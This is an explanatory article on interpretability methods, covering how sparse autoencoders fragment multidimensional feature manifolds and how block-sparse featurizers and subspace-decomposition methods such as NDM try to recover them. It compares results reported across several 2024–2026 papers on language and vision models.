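In a plane, adding a direction to the two basis directions can lower the loss because the sparsity penalty grows with the sum of the coefficients. To reach a point at 45° on a circle of radius one, the two basis coefficients must add up to 1.41, while a direction pointing straight at it needs a coefficient of only 1. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the lowest possible loss at that point is 0.131 with the basis alone and 0.095 with the diagonal added.

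The gains soon shrink, however. With N evenly spaced one-sided directions, the coefficients for a point halfway between two of them must add up to t/cos(π/N). This is 1.41t for four directions, 1.08t for eight and 1.01t for 24, and it never falls below t. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this pattern when they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. With more latents, each covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

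Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that the theorem does not cover TopK training, which has no penalty on the latents' values. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that every input gets the best possible coefficients, whereas a real SAE has to compute its coefficients with a simple encoder.

### What trained autoencoders do

The encoder seems to make a large difference. When Michaud and colleagues let the length of the synthetic activations vary between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about 2d latents, which again suggests a set of axes with two latents each. The L1 argument holds at every length, so finer tiling would still have lowered the loss if the encoder had produced ideal coefficients.

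The likely obstacle is that a ReLU latent has a fixed threshold, so the range of angles over which it fires depends on the activation's length. A latent that fires within 22.5° of its direction when the activation has length 1 fires within about 62° at length 2 and never fires at length 0.5. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday and month features do vary in length, forming something like a cone. A TopK encoder might behave differently because it compares latents with one another, and making the activation longer does not change their order (apart from the effect of constant offsets).

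In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a language model. They say that an SAE *captures* a manifold if a fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it, using no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. Shattering is the opposite extreme, in which different latents cover different parts of the manifold with almost no overlap. Dilution is between the two, with many latents covering overlapping regions and no small group of them able to reconstruct the whole manifold.

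The first experiments produced all three outcomes with synthetic data, using 48 manifolds of eight shapes (circles, spheres, helices and so on) in a 128-dimensional space and SAEs with 512 latents. When very few latents could be active, the manifolds shattered. Capture was best at around four active latents, and dilution began above that number. Allowing more active latents therefore does not guarantee a more compact representation, even though it makes the covering theorem's conditions easier to meet.

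Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE, with 64 to 256 active latents, on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the subspace's dimension. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

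Individual latents showed the fragmentation too. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where much of this research took place, describes a temperature manifold with a latent for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. Someone who read the two labels separately would have no reason to think they belonged to one scale.

Two of the examples are less clear. In the space of the weekdays' first three principal components, the latents had separate regions for separate days, but an SAE would also learn that if the weekdays were seven distinct rays, as Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest. For years, many latents responded to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Because a latent for years that end in seven fires once every ten years rather than across a patch of a timeline, it looks more like part of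 a separate feature for the digit, which would make the year at least partly reducible.

The representation of months in a Mistral 7B SAE looks more like dilution. From this SAE, which Engels and colleagues had trained, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on month names.

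### Does tiling crowd out rare features?

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so those that tile the manifold of a common feature cannot represent other features. Michaud and colleagues model training as the allocation of latents among features. They number the features from most to least common and assume that feature i occurs on a share of inputs proportional to i^−(1+α). They also assume that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β, so when β is small, adding latents to tile a manifold keeps reducing the loss, but slowly. The best allocation gives each feature a number of latents proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1/(1+β).

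If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and a growing share of new latents goes to features the SAE has already found. A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation with α at 0.5, the most common feature was a manifold with a very small β and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

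Whether real SAEs are in this position depends on α and β, and neither is well known. Michaud and colleagues estimate an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of some published SAEs fire, though tiling would distort such an estimate. On synthetic spheres of six to eight dimensions with a fixed length, β was only about 0.05, which would be deep in the bad regime. But when the length varied, the loss levelled off so early that there was no reason to keep adding latents. Michaud and colleagues consider this result probably the strongest argument against the worry, but they leave the question open.

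They also looked for the near-parallel directions that fine tiling should produce. In SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very similar neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they inspected, those neighbours never fired. This makes it unlikely that a large share of the dictionary finely tiles a few manifolds. Coarse tiling could still be common, since a cosine similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14°, and this search would miss twelve latents spaced 30° apart around a circle.

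### Recovering a feature from the arrangement of directions

If an SAE has split a feature among several latents, one can try to regroup them after training. Engels and colleagues did this by comparing the latents' directions. For Mistral 7B, they linked every two directions whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected set as a cluster. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering, which divides the latents into a chosen number of groups based on their similarities. They then ran the SAE on many activations and, for each cluster, kept only the contributions of its latents, skipping inputs on which none of them fired. This gave a cloud of points for each cluster, which they inspected by eye or passed to their tests for irreducibility. They found the circles of weekdays and months this way.

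The method can recover a feature only if the autoencoder has split it among enough latents. At a threshold of 0.5, evenly spaced latents on a flat circle link up only if there are at least six. The four latents of a compact solution are perpendicular or opposite to one another, so they would never form a cluster. Bhalla and colleagues raise the same objection and add that latents on adjacent parts of a manifold need not have similar directions. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multidimensional features besides the circles, and name a weak clustering method as one possible reason.

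The method's success is a problem for the ordinary account of superposition, as Mendel, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). Suppose we describe an activation space by listing its features and saying that each activation is a sparse sum of their directions. If superposition fully explained the space, the directions could point anywhere, as long as they were nearly perpendicular. Someone else should then be able to build an equivalent space from our description, perhaps with added information about which features tend to occur together. But they would have no reason to put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Mendel finds the order of the days around the circle more striking than the fact that their directions are similar or share a plane.

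The SAE's decoder matrix contains every direction, but a large table of numbers is no more an explanation than the network's own weights. Mendel also suspects that circles are only the easiest case to notice, because they fit in a flat plot and researchers already knew them from small networks trained on modular addition. Two-dimensional maps of SAE directions show much other structure, with related features grouped together, and superposition alone gives no reason to expect it.

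The multidimensional superposition hypothesis explains part of this, since the order of the weekdays becomes part of a single feature's geometry. It does not explain why *different* features with related meanings have similar directions. Correlations may explain more of the geometry than Mendel allowed, since later work found that word co-occurrence statistics are enough to put the months in a circle.

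Mendel also raises the more radical possibility that SAE latents are a by-product of how activations are arranged in space, rather than the units the network computes with. If sentences were points in a space where distance reflected meaning, a sentence about a blue boat would be near other sentences about boats and near other sentences about blue things. A clustering method would find both groups, although the space was not built from groups. If SAE latents arise in a similar way, gathering them into larger clusters would not necessarily reveal the network's units of computation.

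### Grouping latents by when they fire

Later work has looked at which latents fire together instead of where they point. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It assigns each pattern of active latents (sᵢ = 1) and inactive latents (sᵢ = −1) a probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how far latents i and j depend on each other once the model has taken the remaining latents into account. Latents that jointly capture a manifold should have positive couplings, because they fire together. Latents that shatter it should have strong negative ones, because each fires only when the others do not. Dilution gives a mixture of the two, so the method looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

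To compare the Ising couplings with other measures, they took three latents for each of three known manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature). The couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. But nine latents is a very small test, and the same similarity measure had found the weekdays in two other models. On the full SAE, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and also found an unfamiliar manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

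Firing patterns are also ambiguous. A token rarely names two breeds of dog, so latents for different breeds would have negative couplings even if their directions were unrelated, just like latents that each cover part of a circle. Two separate features that often occur in the same texts would have positive couplings, like latents for the axes of a plane. The Ising model removes indirect dependence that runs through other latents, but the remaining direct dependence could come from either the network's geometry or the way concepts occur together in text. A group found this way is therefore only a candidate and still has to pass a test for irreducibility.

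*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) measures how much correlated features reduce the accuracy of such methods. It uses a synthetic data set of 64 straight and 64 curved features, with four active in each sample, and scores how well each method recovers a feature's contribution (1 would be perfect). Single SAE latents scored 0.36. When the features occurred independently, two ways of grouping latents by their firing statistics scored 0.60 and 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, these scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59. The method whose score fell less used partial correlations, which, like the Ising couplings, discount dependence that runs through other latents.

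Real activations may be harder still. Jerpelea and Ananthram report trying correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs for vision models "without great success". Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping after training a workaround until dictionaries can learn multidimensional features directly.

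## How can a dictionary learn subspaces instead of directions?

Regrouping latents after training works only if the trained SAE contains enough evidence to identify the groups. One can instead fix the groups before training by dividing the dictionary into small blocks of directions and switching each block on or off as a whole. This block-sparse dictionary limits the number of active blocks but not the values inside them.

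In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trace the idea of learning subspaces to two older methods. The first is independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer used in 2000 to learn small groups of filters from natural images. Each group spans a subspace, and the length of an image's projection on it measures how strongly the feature is present. Like the response of a complex cell in the visual cortex, this length depends on an edge's orientation but not on its exact position. The second is the group lasso, a regression method that Yuan and Lin published in 2006. It sorts the variables into groups and penalises the sum of the lengths of the groups' coefficient vectors, so the fitted model tends to keep or drop whole groups.

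Independent subspace analysis discards the position within each subspace. Fel and colleagues keep it because, for a feature like the weekday, the position encodes which day it is.

### Encode, rank, keep, decode

Fel and colleagues call their design a block-sparse featurizer (BSF), a featurizer being any method that splits activations into features. The dictionary has G blocks of r directions each, which form the columns of the matrices D₁ to D_G. A linear encoder turns an activation x into r numbers for every block:

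z_g = W_g x + c_g

The BSF computes the length, or norm, ‖z_g‖ of each of these short vectors, keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. The decoder then adds up the contributions of the remaining blocks:

x ≈ Σ D_g z_g

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction. Suppose there are three blocks of two directions each, k is 2, and the encoder outputs (3, −4), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The norms are 5, 1.41 and 2, so the BSF drops (1, 1) and passes the other two vectors to the decoder unchanged.

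The decoder has the same form as the multidimensional superposition hypothesis, with D_g replacing Vᵢ and z_g replacing the feature's value. The norm of z_g therefore measures how strongly the feature is present.

The encoder has no ReLU, so its outputs can be negative. If they could not, a block with two perpendicular directions would reach only the quarter of the plane between them, and covering a full circle would take four such blocks. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU mattered for every version of the method.

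### Why only a block's norm counts

The directions inside a block are arbitrary. For any rotation Q of the r coordinates,

D_g z_g = (D_g Qᵀ)(Q z_g)

so we can rotate a block's directions within their subspace, rotate its numbers to match, and get the same contribution. Rotating a two-dimensional block by 45° turns the numbers (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). An L1 penalty would charge 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after it, although the feature is the same. The norm is 1 in both cases. A penalty that does not depend on the choice of axes can depend on a block only through its norm.

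The same change removes the reason an L1-trained SAE adds directions to a plane it already spans. Extra directions no longer lower the penalty, because the penalty is now the same for all points at the same distance from zero.

Fel and colleagues also derive a penalty on the number of active blocks from a probabilistic model. They assume that each block is active with probability p, independently of the others. The numbers in an active block are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R and volume V, and the activation is the sum of the blocks' contributions plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². If m of the G blocks are active, the logarithm of the prior is

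(G − m) log(1 − p) + m log(p/V)

Each additional active block therefore lowers it by log((1 − p)V/p), wherever in the ball the block's numbers lie. Finding the most probable explanation of an activation then means minimising

½ ‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λm, with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p)

The exact value of λ means little, because the derivation compares the probability of being inactive with a probability density, and V depends on the units of z. The form of the penalty is more useful, because it depends on whether a block is active but not on the position within it, which matches how the BSF treats presence and value.

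Minimising this expression exactly would require searching through combinations of blocks, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. Fel and colleagues propose three approximations.

### Vanilla, Grassmannian and Group Lasso

The Vanilla BSF is the version described above, with a separately learned encoder and decoder and a fixed k. Training limits the size of each D_g. Without a limit, the model could shrink a block's directions and enlarge its numbers in proportion, which would rank the block higher without changing its contribution.

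The Grassmannian BSF takes its name from the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. The directions within each block are perpendicular unit vectors, and the encoder reuses them:

z_g = γ D_gᵀ x

where γ is one learned number for the whole dictionary. The norm of z_g is then proportional to the length of the activation's projection on the block's subspace, so the BSF keeps the k subspaces that contain the most of x. This version has about half as many parameters, but the encoder cannot correct for overlap. If two subspaces are not perpendicular, each block also picks up part of the other's feature.

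The Group Lasso BSF has no fixed k. It adds λ Σ ‖z_g‖ to the training loss and shortens every block's vector by a learned threshold θ_g:

z_g → max(1 − θ_g/‖z_g‖, 0) z_g

With a threshold of 1, (3, −4) becomes (2.4, −3.2), which has the same direction and a norm of 4 instead of 5. Any vector shorter than 1 becomes zero, so the number of active blocks can vary from input to input. This suits activations whose number of features also varies. The drawback is that the blocks leave many of their dimensions unused. When Fel and colleagues trained blocks of 16 directions on a vision model, the Group Lasso blocks used about 17% of their dimensions, while the other two kinds used around 60% or more.

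### Recovery on synthetic manifolds

Fel and colleagues first tested the BSFs on the kind of synthetic data that Jerpelea and Ananthram later used to test regrouping. Each data point was the sum of four features from a set of 64 straight and 64 curved ones, and each feature lay in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To score a dictionary, Fel and colleagues matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, then measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that block alone explained.

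The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on average, and a reconstruction using the true subspaces scored 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though the test gave it as many latents per feature as the feature's subspace has dimensions. This SAE was a Vanilla BSF with one direction per block, so its latents could be negative and two of them could have represented a circle. Its low score therefore reflects how training distributed the latents rather than a limit on what they could represent.

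The test favours the BSFs because the data follow exactly the model from which Fel and colleagues derived them. Each method's result also comes from its best setting in a sweep, chosen using the true features, which are unknown in a real network.

Two other recent methods with multidimensional units did worse. One is the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which Shafran and colleagues applied to language models in 2026. An MFA assumes that each activation comes from a single component c of the mixture:

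x = μ_c + A_c u + noise

Here μ_c is the component's centre, A_c spans its low-dimensional subspace, and u is a random position within that subspace. When several components could have produced an activation, the MFA averages their reconstructions with weights that sum to one. These weights reflect uncertainty about which component produced the activation and do not mean that several are present.

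Suppose two features contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the activation is (1, 1). If the MFA has one component for each feature, its average lies on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the closest it can get to the activation is (0.5, 0.5). It could instead have one component for every combination of features, but there are more than 10 million ways to choose four features out of 128. The MFA scored 0.38.

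Fel and colleagues then kept the MFA's learned subspaces but selected several of them for each activation and fitted their sum. The score rose to 0.88, so the MFA had found useful subspaces and failed mainly in how it combined them. They call this fix a heuristic because it abandons the MFA's assumption that each activation belongs to a single region. The synthetic data were constructed in a way that favors sums over mixtures. If activations in a real network fell into separate regions, the MFA's assumption would be the better one.

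The other method, Francel's SMixAE (2026), sends each activation through many small networks and keeps those with the strongest output. It scored 0.71, and Francel had already noted that it struggled on this kind of data. Fel and colleagues removed SMixAE's version of the ReLU and selected a fixed number of blocks for each activation instead of selecting across a whole batch. These two changes raised the score to 0.85.

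### How many bits does a description take?

For a real network there are no known features to compare with, and reconstruction error is a poor substitute. The error falls whenever a dictionary gets more blocks, more active blocks or larger blocks, so it always favours the largest dictionary. Fel and colleagues instead ask how many bits it would take to send an activation to someone else with a fixed tolerance δ for error:

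L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(e) + L(D)/N

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the G blocks, so the first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active ones. The other terms are the bits needed for the numbers z inside those blocks, for the remaining error e, and for the dictionary D, which is shared among N activations. A number with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits. If its variance is 15 times the tolerance δ, it takes two bits.

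In a dictionary of 4,096 directions with 32 active at a time, identifying the active directions takes log₂ C(4096, 32) ≈ 266 bits. If the same directions form 1,024 four-dimensional blocks, eight active blocks also provide 32 coefficients. Identifying those blocks takes only log₂ C(1024, 8) ≈ 65 bits. This saves about 200 bits, but the blocks allow far fewer combinations of directions. If the features do not fit into blocks, the reconstruction gets worse and the remaining error takes more bits to encode.

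Fel and colleagues applied this measure to DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. To choose the tolerance, they rounded its activations more and more coarsely. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until the rounding had removed 20% of the variance, while depth estimation began to get worse at about 10%. With a tolerance of 20%, the Grassmannian BSF described activations in fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions.

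However, these results do not measure the saving in the example, because each comparison keeps the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed. Identifying the active blocks therefore takes the same amount of information for every block size. In such a comparison, a dictionary of four-dimensional blocks has four times as many directions and active numbers as the SAE. It does better because the reduction in remaining error outweighs the extra information needed to describe the numbers and the dictionary. For the Vanilla BSF, the best block size was between one and three, and a block size of one is just an SAE. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

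### What blocks find in vision models

The image classifier InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that detect curves, each within a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents divide the orientations in the same way, with fewer gaps. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16 directions per block and found one block that was active for curves at every orientation.

As a curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution traced a loop that went round once in one plane, twice in another and three times in a third. These planes held 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. When the researchers replaced everything except the loop that went round once with noise of equal strength, the other two loops disappeared, so the BSF had not created them. A single block represents all three loops, though this kind of structure is easy to mistake for several features. The month vectors from word statistics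 have a similar structure.

Blocks also detected image classes in DINOv3 better than SAE latents did, but these results are harder to interpret because part of the advantage may come from extra supervision. For each of 1,000 classes, Fel and colleagues looked for the single block that best detected the class. They used the class labels to fit the most informative direction inside each block, whereas an SAE latent has only one direction, which leaves nothing to fit.

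The norm of another block followed the amount of sunlight on 3D models as a simulated sun moved, and this held for every object tested. This shows that the BSF can separate lighting from shape, but it is weaker evidence that lighting needs a multidimensional feature, because a norm is a single number.

### Blocks for language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that their method would fit language less well than vision, because a sum of independent blocks ignores how a text unfolds over time. Dalili and Mahdavi did apply blocks to language models, with a design they call the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). It selects blocks by norm like the Vanilla BSF and adds a penalty on the number of dimensions each block uses:

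λ Σ ‖D_g W_g‖_*

The product D_g W_g is the linear map from an activation to block g's contribution. Its singular values are the factors by which it scales up to r perpendicular directions, and the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is their sum. The penalty shrinks all the singular values and can push small ones to zero, so a six-dimensional block could shrink to two dimensions to fit a circle, or to one to fit a line. Rotating the block's axes does not change the product, so this penalty does not favour any basis either.

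Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the penalty also discourages splitting it across blocks. The theorem assumes that one block is active at a time, that blocks are at least as large as the feature's subspace, and that λ is below a limit. Suppose two blocks each handle half of the sphere. Both halves vary along every dimension of the subspace, so each block needs all those dimensions and the penalty counts them twice. The best solution therefore uses one block for the whole feature. The proof does not extend to activations that contain several features, where the encoder would also have to learn to select the right blocks.

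In practice, the penalty moves blocks only part of the way towards the right size. On synthetic data with ten directions per block, it reduced the effective dimension of blocks that held one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2. Blocks that held eight-dimensional features barely changed, from 8.1 to 7.9.

### Absorption and member prediction in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 4,096 blocks of six directions and 20 active blocks per token. They compared it with three kinds of SAE that also had 24,576 directions and about 120 active numbers per token.

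One measure is absorption, which occurs when the latents that normally represent a feature are weak or inactive and others represent it instead. For example, a latent for words that begin with "s" might stay inactive on "snake" because a latent for snakes also encodes the first letter. Anyone relying on the "s" latent would miss that word. On a standard first-letter benchmark, mean absorption was 11.3% for SASA and 21.7% for the best SAE.

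In a similar test on ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries, mean absorption was 23.9% for SASA and 46.4% for the best SAE. A linear classifier using the units that detect a family also identified which member was present 86.2% of the time with one SASA block, compared with 68.9% with up to six latents from the best SAE.

However, SASA's reconstructions were worse than the SAEs'. The score measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, where 100% means as well as with the originals and 0% means no better than with zeros. SASA scored 98.7% and the SAEs 99.6% to 99.7%, so SASA's shortfall from 100% was three to four times as large. Its blocks were also somewhat harder to describe in words than single latents.

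SASA's advantage on first letters depends on the settings. With 60 active numbers instead of 120, the best SAE had slightly lower mean absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%). With twice as many directions and 120 active numbers, all but one kind of SAE did better than SASA. The result for concept families is more robust, since SASA had the lowest mean absorption at all three dictionary sizes and all three sparsities. But that test compares whole SASA blocks with single SAE latents, and a block with six directions can cover more of a family. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the blocks to two directions, family absorption rose to 43.4%.

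The member-prediction test has a subtler bias, because it counted only units that were active on at least half of a family's examples. This excludes a latent that responds only to Tuesday, although seven such latents, one for each day, would identify the weekday very well. The SAEs may therefore still encode the member in latents that the test left out. The result shows only that, among units that respond to the family as a whole, those in SASA carry more information about the member, which is what we want if we intend to interpret a block as one feature.

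### Blocks that split and merge

A block can hold a whole feature, but training does not always produce blocks that do. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained Grassmannian BSFs with 256 three-dimensional blocks on their version of the synthetic data. A single block recovered 0.77 of a feature's variance on average, well below the 0.93 to 0.97 in the original tests. They used one fixed setting, whereas Fel and colleagues reported the best of many, which may explain part of the gap. The BSF's score stayed at 0.77 when features were correlated, although correlations had lowered the scores of methods that regroup SAE latents.

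A feature that did not fit into one block usually needed exactly two. Which features split depended on the random initialization, and every feature fit into one block in at least one of ten runs. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting. Allowing more active blocks than active features made splitting worse, and when there were twice as many, every feature split.

The two blocks in each pair held nearly perpendicular parts of a manifold's subspace, whereas tiling latents cover different parts of the manifold itself. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Early on, both blocks began to specialise in the same feature, and their subspaces became more alike. The subspaces then moved apart until each block held what the other lacked. The researchers suspect that each block receives training signals mainly from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces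 small initial differences, but they say they do not fully understand the process.

The opposite error also occurs, and in some cases one three-dimensional block held up to three separate linear features. Merging features that occur together reduces the number of active blocks, and the reconstruction error does not penalise it. A learned block could therefore be half of an irreducible feature or a combination of several, and the tests for irreducibility can detect only the combination.

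Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, which should reduce merging because a one-dimensional feature could then have a one-dimensional block to itself, but every version failed. Larger blocks tend to have larger norms, so ranking by norm favoured the three-dimensional blocks. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead. Subtracting an amount for each dimension did not help, and neither did replacing the fixed k with a threshold and a penalty. They calculated that a good assignment of features to mixed-size blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks. But features settle into blocks early in training, and gradient descent does not move them later because that would raise the loss before lowering it.

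They had more success against splitting with a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. The rule goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest and selects k of them. It skips a block if its subspace overlaps with a selected block's subspace by more than 0.1 on their scale, and records a win for the selected block. Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer each represent part of it on the same input, so each has to learn the whole feature, and their overlap grows. Once the overlap exceeds 0.5, the block with more wins keeps the feature permanently. The rule takes effect only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks overlap at first and later separate on their own.

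On the synthetic data with correlated features, Tournament Top-K raised the share of manifolds that a single block recovered well from 0.77 to 0.90. Jerpelea and Ananthram did not report testing the rule on a real network, where it may be riskier. The synthetic features had random subspaces, so a large overlap usually meant duplication. In language models, different features with related meanings often have similar directions, and the rule could suppress one of them when both are present.

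Splitting also occurs outside synthetic data. When the same researchers trained ordinary BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, most features were spread over several blocks. To see the effect of removing a feature, they had to remove quite a few blocks at once.

### Guiding blocks with labels

Labels can also be used to gather a feature into one block. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, trained Vanilla BSFs on DINOv3 activations from photographs in which people had outlined objects from 75 categories. They used one block per category, far fewer blocks than in the other experiments, and initialised each with the directions along which activations on that category's objects were strongest.

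After a period of ordinary training, blocks were assigned to categories and two terms were added to the loss. One rewards a block for reproducing the difference between the average activation on an object and the average activation elsewhere in the image. The other rewards it for having a large norm on the object and a small one on the background. The BSF needs labels only during training.

Chang and Krutsylo evaluated the blocks by showing a language model the image regions to which each block responded most strongly, without revealing the training method. The model judged whether pairs of regions shared a specific meaning, such as an object type or a material. GGF scored 93.4% on average, compared with 83.4% for SLiCS, an earlier method that also learns a group of directions for each labelled concept. A Vanilla BSF trained with the same object losses scored 67.9%. GGF's higher score than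 Vanilla BSF is due to its initialisation and an automatic adjustment of the losses' weights.

Some of the benefit extended to categories without labels. When Chang and Krutsylo withheld about half of the categories from the guidance, the best single GGF block for a withheld category detected it in 66.1% of the images that contained it, compared with 59.2% for the Vanilla BSF with object losses. Both had about 5% false positives.

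Still, the guidance depends on concepts that people have already named and outlined, and an object category may not match a feature of the network. Reviewers would judge a block that responds consistently to baseball gloves the same way whether it contained one curved feature or several independent ones, such as features for colour and viewing angle.

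## Can an activation space be divided into orthogonal subspaces without labels?

The blocks in a dictionary can overlap, and most of them are inactive on any given input. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, instead rotate the activation space once and divide it into a few orthogonal subspaces that together fill it. Every activation then has a position in every subspace. Rotations are reversible, so the division loses no information and there is no reconstruction error to minimise. There is also no sparsity penalty. Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), looks for a good rotation and good subspace sizes using only a sample of activations.

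### Features that exclude each other

Elhage and colleagues explained superposition by sparsity, but Huang and Hahn suspect that mutual exclusion is more fundamental. If the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token, so the features for possible previous tokens never interfere with one another and a network can pack them tightly. The previous token and the topic of the text, however, are always both present, so a network makes fewer errors if it keeps their features at right angles. Huang and Hahn call a set of mutually exclusive features a feature group, and they expect each group to have its own subspace.

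The first test used the toy network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with a 12-dimensional state and 40 features in two groups of 20. Each group was inactive on a quarter of the inputs, and on the rest one random feature in the group took a value between 0 and 1. After training, features from different groups were orthogonal, while those in the same group overlapped. Each group took up five dimensions, and the network reconstructed all but 5.9% of the variance.

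### Rotate, cut, find neighbours, merge

Let x be an activation with d entries and R an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the space and may also reflect it. NDM computes y = Rx and cuts the coordinates of y into S consecutive pieces, y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽ˢ⁾. For each activation n and each subspace s, it then looks for the activation m whose piece is closest to that of n. The same activation can have different neighbours in different subspaces. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce

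(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖yₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − yₘ⁽ˢ⁾‖

while keeping R orthogonal, and the search for neighbours starts again with the new R.

Suppose a three-dimensional space has one group of three features in the horizontal plane and another group of two along the vertical axis. Each activation is the sum of one feature from each group. If we split the space into the plane and the axis, the activations projected onto the plane lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. If we instead pair the vertical axis with a horizontal one, the projected activations spread over the plane they form, and the neighbours are further away.

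Gradient descent cannot set the number of subspaces, so NDM starts with many small ones of equal size. At regular intervals, it estimates the mutual information between each pair and divides it by the pair's total number of dimensions. It merges the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, and from then on searches for neighbours in the merged subspace. Training stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. In GPT-2 small, NDM started with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions and, with the best settings, ended with 11 to 13, depending on the layer.

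### Why closer neighbours mean less dependence

Total correlation extends mutual information to more than two quantities:

C = Σₛ H(y⁽ˢ⁾) − H(y)

Dependence among the subspaces can be measured as the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy H(y). This difference is zero only if all the subspaces are independent. A rotation does not change H(y), so any rotation that lowers the sum lowers the dependence by the same amount.

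For example, two independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit of length, and in this unit each number has zero bits of entropy, as does the pair. If we rotate the axes by 45°, each coordinate has a longer range and an entropy of 0.22 bits. The pair's entropy is still zero, so the new coordinates have 0.44 bits of mutual information.

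Distances come in through a standard estimate of entropy:

H(y⁽ˢ⁾) ≈ (dₛ/N) Σₙ log εₙ + constant

Here dₛ is the number of dimensions of the subspace, and εₙ is proportional to the distance from point n to its nearest neighbour. Tightly clustered points have low entropy. NDM minimises plain distances, without the logarithm or the factor dₛ, so it reduces total correlation only approximately. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic and report that adding the logarithm did not help. They also found that the mutual information between subspaces fell considerably after training.

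NDM thus does for the entire space roughly what Engels and colleagues' separability index does for a single candidate plane. Both have the same trouble with independent features whose directions are not perpendicular.

In the toy network, NDM recovered the two groups without access to the features or the weights. It started from six planes and ended with two six-dimensional subspaces, each depending on only one group. With 400 features in four groups and 64 dimensions, it found five subspaces instead of four, one with only two dimensions. Huang and Hahn attribute such errors mostly to the rotation getting stuck. In the toy experiments they freed it by randomly mixing pairs of subspaces during training, but early trials on language models showed no benefit.

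### Do known variables land in one subspace?

A language model has no list of true features to compare results with, so Huang and Hahn used two circuits in GPT-2 small that other researchers had identified. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. The other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They knew from these circuits which layer and token position held a given piece of information after the model had gathered it and before later layers used it.

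They changed that piece of information in the prompt, for instance by swapping the order of the first two names. They then ran the original prompt with the contents of one subspace replaced by those from the changed prompt. They measured the effect on the output as the drop in the difference between the two names' scores, or, for the years, the drop in the total probability of valid years. If a subspace corresponds to a variable, one subspace should account for nearly all of the effect.

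The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures this concentration. If patching subspace i has effect Δᵢ, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

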